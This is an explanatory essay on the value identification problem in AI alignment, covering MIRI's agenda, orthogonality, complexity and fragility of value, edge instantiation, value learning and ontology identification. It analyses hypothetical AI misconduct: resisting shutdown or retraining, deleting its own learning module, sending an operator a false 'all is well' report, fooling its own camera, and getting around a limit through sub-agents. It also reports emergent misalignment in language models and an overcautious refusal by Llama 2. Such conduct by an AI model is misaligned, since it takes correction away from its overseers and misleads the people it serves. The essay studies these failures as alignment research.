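# The value identification problem: specifying what an AI should value

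## What the problem is and what it separates

The value identification problem is the task of telling an advanced AI which outcomes are valuable, clearly enough that it can distinguish them from outcomes without value. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the problem its name and used it on Arbital, a reference site where he and others wrote up much of the early theory of AI alignment. The problem is part of the research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to make smarter-than-human AI arrive sooner. According to a strategy update by MIRI (2024), the assumption at the time was that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to how to align such an AI with human values.

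The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that MIRI quoted on its website, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pictures intelligence and motivation as two axes of a graph, with a logically possible agent at every point. The thesis is about which minds could exist, not which ones engineers are likely to build. But if it is true, we can't assume that a machine will have good goals just because it is intelligent, so someone has to specify them.

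Researchers at MIRI usually wrote a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent tries to make that number as high as it can. "Value" is a placeholder for whatever we really want, or should want, from an AI, and using the word doesn't commit anyone to a theory of what that is.

For a problem with so much written around it, Arbital's *Value identification problem* is very short: three sentences. One gives the definition. Another names two foreseeable difficulties, and the last singles out complexity of value, the claim that no short description of a goal captures what people want, as a central one. Six further pages sit under the entry:

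- Happiness maximizer, an AI whose goal is happiness.
- Edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme case that nobody had in mind, such as a universe full of the smallest objects that can be happy.
- Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data. The AI sees pixels from a webcam, while the goal concerns the patients in front of it.
- Goal-concept identification, or how to say "strawberry" to an AI so that it brings a real one.
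- Ontology identification, or how to link a utility function to an AI's model of the world when nobody knows in advance what that model will look like.
- Environmental goals, or how to get an AI to aim at things out in the world and not just at its own sense data.

Yudkowsky calls the problem a subcategory of alignment but does not name the other subcategories. His entry therefore does not separate this problem, working out what an AI should aim at, from the problem of building an AI that reliably aims at it. That distinction is clearest in a talk that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave at Google in 2017.

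### The broom and the cauldron

Soares described a deliberately simplified pipeline. A group of humans has an intended value function, V. Human values are complicated and depend on context, so people use a learning process to try to capture V instead of writing it out by hand. The AI ends up with a goal, U, which may not match V. A search process then predicts the results of actions in the available set, A, and picks an action a that makes E[U | a], the expected value of U if the system does a, as large as its resources allow. Soares called this step "sorta-argmax". Argmax means the input that gives a function its highest output, and the "sorta" reflects that no real machine has time to check every action.

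His example was Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. In this analogy, Mickey is a programmer and the spell is a program. He writes a scoring function, such as 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if not, and has the broom search for actions that score well. The broom fills the cauldron, keeps fetching water, and floods the room.

Soares gave two reasons for the flood. First, the scoring function leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, including a dry floor, so a flood doesn't lower the broom's score. Second, the broom maximises its expected score. If it puts the probability that the cauldron is full at 99.9%, its expected score is 0.999, and adding another bucket in case there is a leak would raise that slightly. Nothing in the scoring function counts against adding more water, so the broom keeps adding buckets, and a goal that looked small and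 finite becomes open-ended.

This broom follows its program throughout, but the U it pursues is wrong. A different fault would be a broom whose U is right, including what it says about the floor, but whose search steers by something else. Soares illustrated this with human evolution. Natural selection shaped brains for a single outcome, the spread of genes, but the brains ended up with goals like love, beauty and good food. Pursuing those goals went along with reproduction on the ancestral savanna, but it doesn't when people use birth control. He expected something similar from gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a system step by step towards a higher score. The resulting system could have an internal goal that matches the score during training but diverges from it in new surroundings. A broom trained this way might have the goal of keeping water moving, which would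 look the same as filling a cauldron until the cauldron was full.

These failures need different repairs. Rewriting the scoring function doesn't help if something else determines what the broom does, and tying the search more closely to the original score only makes the broom flood the room more reliably. The broom's pursuit of ever-higher probability is harder to classify. It could be addressed by choosing a U that rewards restraint or by limiting how hard the search optimizes, an approach MIRI had as a research topic under the name "mild optimization".

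Soares also described a hypothetical case in which only the specification problem remains. A box takes any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the function's output extremely large. Its search is perfect, and it optimizes exactly the function it is given. Soares said he would know how to use such a box to cause a random catastrophe, but not how to do any good with it.

### Three challenges and six topics

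MIRI had organised its research along these lines before the talk. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets three challenges, each with its own research area. The first is to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has (highly reliable agent designs), the second is to specify beneficial goals formally (value specification), and the third is to make sure the agent helps its programmers improve it, since early mistakes are inevitable (error-tolerant agent designs). Value specification is roughly Yudkowsky's value identification. The other two areas concern how to build the agent rather than what it should value.

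Highly reliable agent designs took up four of the agenda's six topics:

- Realistic world-models. The standard theory puts the agent outside its environment, looking in. How should a machine learn about a world that contains the machine?
- Decision theory. An agent plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Textbook causal reasoning recommends defecting, although the two copies are bound to do the same thing and would both gain by cooperating.
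- Logical uncertainty. A reasoner can know exactly how a contraption works and still not know where the ball will come out, because it has no time to work through every step. Ordinary probability theory has no room for this kind of ignorance.
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot compute in advance everything the successor will do. On what grounds could it trust the successor?

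This work aimed to understand in principle what a dependable agent would be, and human values hardly come into it. Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing would be enough. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, set to evolve an oscillator, turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* adds a wider motive, which was that the institute wanted developers of the first general reasoning machines to choose among designs that people could understand better than the AI of the day.

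Error tolerance covered what MIRI calls corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. An agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it will achieve less of that goal if it is shut down or given a different one. The standard toy problem is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the press. In his talk, Soares described one attempt, which adjusts the utilities so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. The resulting agent is equivalent to one that assigns the button press a probability of zero. It leaves the button alone, but it will also approve a software update that deletes the button's code as useless.

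The remaining topic, and the only one of the six on value specification, was value learning, which means having an AI infer what to value from examples, behaviour or feedback. Soares and Fallenstein called a solution "vital", but they had chosen topics on which people could make progress at the time, and more of those concerned reliability than any other area. They granted that a more intuitive list would lean further towards value learning or towards constraining AI. The published work also leaned towards reliability. *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, an older MIRI research page, lists four papers under highly reliable agent design and two under error tolerance and value learning, one of which is about learning values.

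The border between the areas was never very firm. Arbital lists ontology identification as a difficulty of value identification, whereas Soares and Fallenstein put it under reliable agents, as part of realistic world-models. Either place makes sense, since ontology identification means linking a goal to a world-model.

An AI could be clever enough to work out what its makers intended and still not adopt those intentions, unless someone had deliberately built it to pursue them. Specification therefore remains a serious problem even if a superintelligent machine would understand what its makers meant. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with contraception. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but this has not led them to find contraceptives abhorrent or to feel that they should bring their preferences into line with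 the process that made them.

The example of natural selection seems to be strong proof that an agent can understand a goal without adopting it, but it is weaker as a forecast about AI. Natural selection has no intentions (Soares and Fallenstein warn against treating it as a person), and it involved no inspection of brains partway through to see which goals were forming, which developers can at least try to do with AI systems. How large the gap between understanding and adopting will be in systems that people train on purpose is an empirical question, and much of the later dispute over language models is about it.

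### A strawberry, or everything people value

"Telling an AI what is valuable" can mean two tasks of very different size. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* covers the small one, which is getting one local, ordinary concept across to the AI. In its example, the user wants the AI to give Sally a strawberry, an edible one, not a plastic or poisonous one. The page sets aside how to stop the AI from mugging someone for the strawberry, how to list every component of human value, and philosophical doubts about what counts as a strawberry.

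A reader asked in the comments whether this was just value learning in the special case where the values are simple, local and philosophically unproblematic. Yudkowsky gave a qualified yes. He thought the field would need separate words for "learn any goal concept" and "learn human normativity", because people were calling both "value". The strawberry task is a case of value learning if that means learning some criterion for preferring one outcome to another, but not if it means learning what humans ought to want, which is much more than the task requires.

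The same reader complained, more basically, that it is hard to tell which of these problems are real until someone says what a goal is, what a concept is, and roughly what the whole system looks like. Yudkowsky replied that a concept sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, sharply or fuzzily. For an agent that stops at "good enough", a goal concept describes the set of worlds it tries to steer into, and a utility function is the more general version. He conceded that a separable goal is more "ephemeral" in a modern neural network trained by reinforcement. This is a sizeable concession, because handing U to a search process assumes that a separable U exists.

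Arbital's entry covers both sizes of task, since the strawberry page and the happiness maximizer both appear under it. Bostrom's term "value loading" means getting the intended values into an AI as the goals it acts on. This includes the adoption step illustrated by the contraception example, so an AI that identified our values perfectly but ignored them would be a failure of loading. Bostrom also treats the technique of loading a value separately from the choice of which values to load. The forum essay *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* later proposed "aimability" for making AI do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for devising goals that lead to the best outcomes. It classes almost all technical work called alignment as aimability. Specifying the strawberry task to an AI would also be aimability, although Yudkowsky files it under value identification.

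### How far the two tasks come apart

Arbital's *AI alignment* argues that the problem does not divide into building an advanced AI and then somehow causing it to produce good outcomes, just as there is no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up. That division is different from the one between specifying a target and pursuing it, which falls within alignment. But the argument does rule out building the AI first and specifying U at the end.

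Soares went further in *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all* (2023), which he posted on 30 January 2023 under his forum name, So8res. The same text appears on MIRI's site as *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition…”* (2023). He had long held that the "lion's share" of the problem lay in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, and much less of it in deciding what to point it at. He expects the first minds people build to be, by default, piles of interconnected kludges with no distinct goal that the rest serves, and their eventual behaviour to depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. Some readers had instead taken him to mean that an AI will contain a tidy "goal slot" and that the hard part is getting the right goal into it. He does think a full superintelligence would end up oriented around a particular goal, but by then it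 would not let anyone change that goal.

Soares's test case is how to build a diamond maximizer, an AI that simply makes as much diamond as possible. Defining diamond takes no moral philosophy, so the example sets aside human values and leaves the problem of aiming an AI at a chosen goal. People often reply with training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, but Soares thinks this misses the question. He already held much the same view in 2017, when he thought the search half of his diagram contained the most important and most neglected safety problems. He says his 2023 post is meant to clear up a misunderstanding rather than argue for the view. One reader asked why he expects minds to settle on a single goal when humans, the only general intelligences we know, seem to stay uncertain about theirs.

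MIRI has since moved away from both tasks. In 2017 it added a new, engineering-heavy line of research, which Soares said had "largely failed" in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020). He was not referring to the 2014 agenda, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale. By January 2024, MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. In late November 2026, MIRI's *Research* described its current focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI models through discussions with policymakers, with alignment research now "a fairly small part" of its activities. That summer's posts on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* covered verifying how others use computing power, compute thresholds for training, and whether society would heed warning shots. Soares is now MIRI's president, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate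 Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026).

The institute's stated reason is that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone too slowly to succeed before a catastrophe. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky hold the stronger view that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first enhance human minds and leave the problem to people with enhanced minds. One commenter who disputed this pessimism guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, many of them starting from similar assumptions, and thought their lack of success was weak evidence that it would stay unsolved.

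## Why human values are hard to specify

Suppose a programmer had to finish an AI in one go, and the AI could never observe people or ask for advice afterwards. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, the programmer would have to write down a great deal about what matters before the AI acted acceptably, and no short piece of code would be enough. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply this by itself. It allows for an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, but an AI that did right might still be easy to build if that took barely more code than a goal of making diamonds.

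"A great deal" has an exact meaning here. The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because one line of code prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it can be much shorter than the record itself. The binary digits of pi look as patternless as the coin tosses, but a short program generates them.

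Arbital derives complexity of value from three smaller claims. Intrinsic complexity means that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Incompressibility means that attempts to reduce those facts to an elegant principle fail. Fragility means that leaving a small part out of a description can lose most or all of the value.

### Many goods, and many facts about each

The usual evidence for intrinsic complexity is the philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* ranks it among the most comprehensive lists of its kind. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure, a good reputation and many other things.

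Some human values may be only means to others. People may value freedom, for example, only because it makes them happier. Arbital's test is to ask what a very powerful happiness maximiser would do. A weak one that could only nudge society might well give people more freedom, but a powerful one could produce more happiness by creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom. Anyone who recoils from that outcome values freedom apart from the happiness it brings.

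A consistent hedonist could accept the brains, since hedonism holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, points out that the view still has adherents more than two thousand years after Epicurus. But a theory with only one good may still take a long program to specify, because hedonists disagree about what pleasure is and a programmer would have to choose a definition.

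Arbital illustrates this with an imagined conversation about "worthwhile happiness". The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After more explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a holodeck, the simulated-reality room from *Star Trek*. The programmer explains that beliefs should be true and that friends should be real people. The AI then asks what makes a relationship with a real person a good one, which the earlier answers didn't settle.

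Arbital introduces this as "a very bad example" that may still give the right intuition, and the AI in it does seem to have learned nothing from humans or their books. The comparison that follows is more useful. Writing the definition by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule that recognises pictures of cats, which is impossible. Computers do recognise cats, using rules they learned from examples, so the comparison supports the claim about hand-written goals but also suggests that an AI could learn its goals from examples instead.

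### Could a short principle sum it all up?

Arbital offers a counting argument for incompressibility. A string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 such strings but only 2^7920 descriptions that are 990 bytes long. Each description describes at most one string, so at most one 1,000-byte string in 2^80, or about one in 10^24, has a description of that length. Including all the shorter descriptions would at most double that share. Arbital gives the figure as "fewer than 1 in 1024", which is correct but far too weak, because 1,024 is 2^10, the number for saving ten bits rather than ten bytes.

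The argument applies only to strings picked at random, however overwhelming the corrected arithmetic makes it look. Human values came from natural selection and culture, and orderly processes often produce compressible results. English text compresses well, for example, and long tables of planetary positions follow from a few laws of motion. The dispute is over whether values are more like those tables or more like coin tosses, and counting strings can't settle it.

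The count does support suspicion of principles formed without looking closely at what people want, and so does the track record. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to the compression of sensory information. Arbital treats both attempts as failures, but grants that there is no central demonstration that every such proposal must fail.

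In one sense, human values might be quite compressible. Arbital allows that a very simple machine could perhaps pick them out by re-running evolution, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. The program would be short, but it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would do terrible things to the minds inside it. Arbital therefore defines complexity of value more narrowly, as the claim that no practical and acceptable method can reliably find a short specification whose results are good enough. This claim is easier to defend than one about the shortest possible program, but the arithmetic about random strings does little to support it.

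### What a small mistake costs

If human value is fragile, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it. The missing 50 bytes could be the part that requires someone conscious to experience the happiness.

Yudkowsky's original essay, *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives three such cases. The first mind has nearly all human values but no boredom, so it replays its single best experience forever. The second has the right feelings but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so no one enjoys them, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He also responds to the objection that a superintelligence would surely avoid pointless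 repetition. He argues that human boredom is one particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce, and that most maximisers would explore for as long as it was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found.

*In Praise of Boredom* picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. It adds that if aliens had evolved just those few, we might want to be their friends. This is rather reassuring, since it implies that many other differences from human values would not be fatal.

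Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, has examined the claim in several essays. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), he frames it as a claim about any two agents: if their values differ slightly, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will be worth little to the other. The closest thing to a formal argument he has found is called "extremal Goodhart". Two scoring rules can agree closely on the options people ordinarily meet, but a very powerful search also considers options far outside that range. If the rules no longer agree there, the option that scores highest on the wrong rule may be no better by the right rule than one chosen at random.

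Carlsmith objects that someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down, since it doesn't always. A world full of paperclips satisfies an agent that wanted at least one paperclip, and someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering would have little objection to it. An agent that cares even a little about what others want might leave them a good deal, particularly if its own wants are easy to satisfy. The examples in Yudkowsky's essay are also an odd sample of "slightly different" values, a point Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace in *An even deeper atheism*. Each example leaves out one component entirely. A learned approximation might instead be slightly wrong everywhere but missing nothing, and it isn't obvious that this would be as bad.

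In the same essay, Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to machines. He has friends who would gladly accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's standard they would destroy nearly all value if they got their way. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) raises a similar objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He argues that its reasoning would condemn any descendants, including human ones, who changed through training or selection. One reply is that AIs will differ from us far more than our descendants or friends do, and Carlsmith accepts that AIs are psychologically much more distant from us. But fragility then becomes a question of degree. It depends on how large a difference in values ruins the outcome and how strongly the search has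 to optimize, and nobody has quantified either.

Carlsmith's later view depends heavily on how hard an AI optimises. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith grants, at least for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to worthless outcomes if an AI optimises them hard enough. He doubts that the same holds for an AI whose job is to follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. Recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a less exact concept of "cat" than producing the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available. Carlsmith concedes that an AI with ambitious goals of its own may find a way around such constraints.

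Yudkowsky himself now puts less emphasis on the near miss. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he writes that the 2025 book "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis". He thinks current methods are too crude to produce even an AI that gets love, fun and novelty right and lacks only music and freedom.

### Facts have a simple core

Learning what is true looks different from learning what is good. Natural selection shaped human brains for questions like where to find fruit and which snakes are poisonous, and the same brains later worked out how planets move. Arbital explains this by saying that all factual questions share a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. A learner that picks up this core from a few problems can apply it to problems unlike any it has seen. It can also correct its false beliefs, because they lead to predictions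 that fail.

If value has no simple core, moral training should generalise worse. An AI that behaves well on the problems it was trained on may do the wrong thing on a very different one, even when its factual knowledge still applies. Arbital recommends suspicion of an AI that gives correct moral answers with no apparent source. On this view, ethics has no simple core for the AI to have found, so it has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

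A result from 2025 bears on this prediction. Betley and colleagues gave language models extra training in writing flawed code, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some declared themselves Nazis. Kwon's *Emergent Misalignment* stresses that nobody had tricked the models into this, and that it appeared across a wide range of everyday questions. If bad conduct in one area spreads to others, perhaps good conduct does too. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts the result as mildly good news, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate*. But whatever the model has learned as "goodness" may merely correlate with the real thing, for instance by giving too much weight to social approval. (An older model, Llama 2, refused to explain how to gut a fish because it considered this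 unethical.) A model may also have a concept of goodness without acting on it.

Complexity of value is a claim about how long a description of human values has to be, and the experiment doesn't refute it. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so a little further training may be enough to select a set of attitudes that occur together in that writing, however complicated the set is. But the result does count against the expectation that moral training won't generalize beyond its examples, which was one of the practical reasons for worrying about complexity.

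### Concepts that depend on what people care about

Even a modest instruction can depend heavily on human values without appearing to. Arbital's *Value-laden* defines a concept as value-laden if nobody could reliably find its boundary without detailed knowledge of what people care about. Suppose an AI is told to cure cancer without important side effects. One treatment raises the patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which probably doesn't matter much. Another raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's mood, which most people would think matters a lot. The AI could predict both changes perfectly and still be unable to tell from the biology which one is "important".

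Common sense includes both factual and value judgments, and the two feel alike to the person making them. A machine can learn how substances affect the human body by studying human bodies, but whether vodka is a poison also depends on what the person asking thinks of its effects.

The word "person" causes worse trouble, because a set of examples can look complete when it isn't. Arbital describes programmers who teach an AI that rocks, shoes and cats are not people and that Alice, Bob and Carol are. They tell it to ask about chimpanzees, dolphins and itself. They don't think to include a cryonically suspended brain, which has been frozen in the hope of reviving its owner later. By most simple measures a frozen brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so the AI may confidently classify it as a non-person and never ask. Arbital says we should presume it is a person until someone proves otherwise.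 A reader may disagree because they doubt that revival is possible or that the same person would wake up, but neither question mattered when classifying Alice or the rocks.

This is why MIRI's researchers liked broader concepts. Instead of teaching an AI which side effects matter, they hoped to have it minimize all of them and check the remaining ones with its operator. The category "any impact" includes everything people care about and much that they don't, and this breadth may make it much easier to describe. Arbital compares it to a library of every possible book, which contains less information than a library with only one, because "every possible book" fully describes the first. One drawback is that the AI will also try to avoid harmless changes or ask about them. A harder problem is that a cure for cancer is supposed to have large effects, so the specification has to mark those effects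 as wanted. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* acknowledges that nobody yet had a formal measure of impact that matched the intuitive meaning.

Some researchers think this picture overstates how much human concepts depend on human values. They argue that the world has a limited number of natural abstractions, meaning concepts that summarise it well for almost any mind that studies it. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree, but there is no slightly different concept it could have instead. On this view, values affect which of the available concepts a mind uses but don't create them, so a programmer could define a human concept by pointing to it, without a full account of human values.

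One objection is that concepts might not be distinct, and might instead shift gradually with a mind's goals. Similarly, the best 100-colour palette for reproducing a photograph of a dog shifts slightly with every change in how a program measures error. Defenders of the view that concepts are distinct reply that the shift is small. If data points fall into six clusters, different methods will disagree about the edges, but they will find six groups, or perhaps three or two, and no number in between.

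If they are right, the problem shrinks considerably, since picking one concept from a short list takes far less information than tracing an irregular boundary. But some of the problem remains, because "awake human" and "mind that might wake up again" could both be on the list, and both fit Alice, Bob, Carol and the rocks. We can choose between them only by appealing to somebody's values. It is less clear that "important" is on the list at all, and some people who expect machines to share our concept of a tree doubt that they will share our concept of the good.

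### Why the best-scoring answer looks so strange

An imperfect description of human values is more worrying because an AI is likely to choose an extreme example that fits it rather than a typical one, a problem called edge instantiation. For example, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, using pictures of smiling people as training data. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces.

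If M is the amount of matter available and s is the amount used for each face, the number of faces is M/s. With M fixed, the only way to get more faces is to make each one smaller. Shrinking each face from one kilogram to one microgram gives a billion times as many. The number is therefore greatest when each face is the smallest object that still counts as a smiling face, which is about as far as possible from the pictures Hibbard had in mind.

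This can happen even if the AI knows the difference between a molecule and a person, because the scoring rule counts both. The rule's vagueness is only part of the problem. A random pick from everything that counts as a smile wouldn't reliably be a tiny one, but maximising reliably produces tiny ones. Arbital credits the AI researcher Stuart Russell with the general principle that when an optimizer maximises some quantities, it tends to drive unconstrained quantities to extremes. For example, optimising for human safety alone would reduce human freedom to zero.

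Ordinary testing might not catch this. A weak AI with the smile goal can only make people smile by pleasing them, so the goal seems to work until the AI becomes capable of something else. Prohibitions don't help much either. If someone forbids the best extreme plan, the next-best plan is probably extreme too. In Arbital's example, programmers tell an AI to move no more than 50 kilograms of material, and it builds other agents that do the moving.

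An all-or-nothing goal gives no extra reward for exceeding the target, but the broom had such a goal and still flooded the room, because extra buckets raised its chance of success. Suppose a sensible plan succeeds 99.9% of the time, and an extreme plan, with guards and backup machines everywhere, succeeds 99.99% of the time. The extreme plan's expected score is only 0.0009 higher, but if nothing else affects the score, the system will choose it. A penalty of more than 0.0009 for the extreme plan would reverse the choice. The programmers would then have to set penalties for everything an extreme plan might damage, which requires knowing what people value.

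Suppose the AI accepts the first plan it finds with an expected score of at least 0.999. The sensible plan now passes, but so does the extreme one, and the AI carries out whichever it finds first. If the part that proposes plans is optimizing something of its own (Arbital's example is disk space), it can propose an extreme plan that serves that goal and still passes. The AI might also decide that the easiest acceptable plan is to build a second AI that maximizes without limit.

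Writing on Arbital, Yudkowsky sees three main ways to keep an AI from pushing whatever its goal leaves out to an extreme. One is to give it a goal that covers everything people care about, which requires solving the whole problem of complex values. The others are to limit how hard the AI optimises and to limit its impact on the world, and both were unsolved when he was writing.

### Does the degree of complexity matter?

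A commenter on Arbital's page about complexity of value asked whether different degrees of complexity call for different policies if nobody is going to hard-code a final goal anyway. In the commenter's view, what we want is obviously not simple and certain enough for us to commit irrevocably to one written specification. The commenter thought this would be true even if every human wanted only as much diamond as possible.

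Yudkowsky answered that this depends on which questions the complexity affects. It might affect only the question of humanity's best long-term destiny, while people could still easily tell good ways of doing a simple-seeming job from catastrophic ones. They could then build what he calls a behaviourist genie, an AI that carries out limited orders without modelling human minds in detail, and leave the large questions for later. But the complexity might also affect small jobs, such as getting an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars, or to pause when somebody presses the pause button. If requests like these are hard to specify safely, giving up on a hard-coded final goal doesn't avoid the problem.

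## Teaching an AI a goal about the real world

If nobody can write down what people value, an AI might learn it from labelled examples, as image classifiers learn to recognise cats. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) asked what such a system would need. It would have to classify outcomes, meaning ways the world could turn out, instead of images. Soares pictured a machine that builds a causal model of the world and takes the action whose outcome it rates highest. People would label some outcomes as good or bad, and the machine would use these examples to adjust its ratings.

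Accurate examples can still fit the wrong goal. In an old machine-learning parable, engineers train a program to spot tanks hidden among trees. They photograph the empty woods on a sunny day and the woods with tanks on a cloudy day. The program does very well on other photographs from those two days but fails on photographs from other days, because it has learned to detect brightness. The same problem can arise with values. Suppose programmers rate real cases of happy people highly and real cases of pointless suffering badly. The simplest rule that fits their ratings may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good, and cheap animatronic dolls satisfy that rule. Programmers could easily leave such dolls out of the data because it is obvious to them that dolls don't count.

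Adding examples helps only with distinctions that somebody has thought of. Soares therefore wanted the AI to find the dimensions on which its data gives little information and ask its operators about them. But there are a great many such dimensions. Every happy person in the data has a brain, and perhaps none of them is standing on a mountain in a gale, so the data can't show whether either fact matters to happiness. Soares imagined a system that asks about wind patterns for a week and elevation for another, and reaches brains long after its programmers have lost interest. Putting the questions in a sensible order takes much of the knowledge that the answers were supposed to supply. He suggested studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, or looking for a compact test of which ambiguities matter, but he had not worked out either approach.

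The AI may also resist further training, because an agent with almost any goal has reason to resist having that goal changed. If it currently rates a world of animatronic dolls highly, its best action by that measure may be to remove the part of itself that learns.

An AI with a good enough model of people could infer, without asking, that people care more about brains than about breezes. Soares called a system that uses such a model a "do what I mean" architecture. It would identify the part of its world-model that represents the operator, extract that person's preferences, and rate outcomes by them. An early technique of this kind is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing.

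Soares objected that the existing versions captured preferences about observations, while people care about what is true. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the money it saved on the operator's comfort, and report that all is well. If the operator trusts the report, their life will seem better in the second case, but almost nobody who knew the facts would choose it.

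### The strawberry and the camera

The same gap appears with the much smaller task of getting an AI to fetch a strawberry. In Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a teacher shows an AI objects and says which are strawberries. The AI receives only patterns of pixels from a webcam. The teacher's labels refer to the objects that caused the pixels, but they fit the pixel patterns just as well. An AI that learned to seek those patterns could achieve its goal by holding a picture of a strawberry in front of its webcam. The teacher can show it a photograph labeled "not a strawberry", but this only rules out photographs that look different from the fruit.

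Arbital proposes a toy version of the problem, which it describes as still pretty difficult. Someone would have to exhibit an algorithm that meets five conditions:

- (a) It has a causal model of its environment.
- (b) It can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of sense data.
- (c) It can learn a goal concept and pursue it.
- (d) It has the potential ability to fool its own senses or make fake versions of objects.
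- (e) It demonstrably learns the goal about the cause, and pursues only that goal even when it could fool itself instead.

Condition (d) makes this a real test. A robot that cannot fake a strawberry will fetch real ones whichever goal it has learned, so we would learn very little from its success.

### Diamonds in a world of atoms

Diamond is easier to define precisely than a strawberry. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) set the task of specifying an AI that would maximize the amount of diamond if it ran on an unphysically large computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. Even this definition was wrong at first. An earlier wording said three other carbon atoms, which describes graphite, and a reader asked whether it should be four.

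With the definition corrected, the agent still has to find diamonds in its own model of the world. This problem is called ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model. The standard idealised agent for studying it is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its sense data and rewards in response to its actions. It gives the most weight to short programs that have predicted its data correctly so far, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under that weighting.

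For AIXI to maximise diamond instead of reward, someone would have to specify where diamonds are represented inside those programs. This is difficult because the programs can have any internal structure, and only their outputs have a known meaning, as predictions of what the webcam will send. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives an extreme case, in which the program that predicts best works by simulating a large universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and is motivated to guess AIXI's next bit of data. To count real diamonds, the scoring rule would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and even this would work only if the civilisation had worked out how much diamond there was in AIXI's world.

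Arbital's next example is an agent with readable hypotheses. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they build it to consider only universes made of classical atoms. Every hypothesis represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The agent can now easily count diamond by counting the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. For each action, it predicts the atoms in every possible universe, counts the diamond, weights each count by that universe's probability, and adds up the results.

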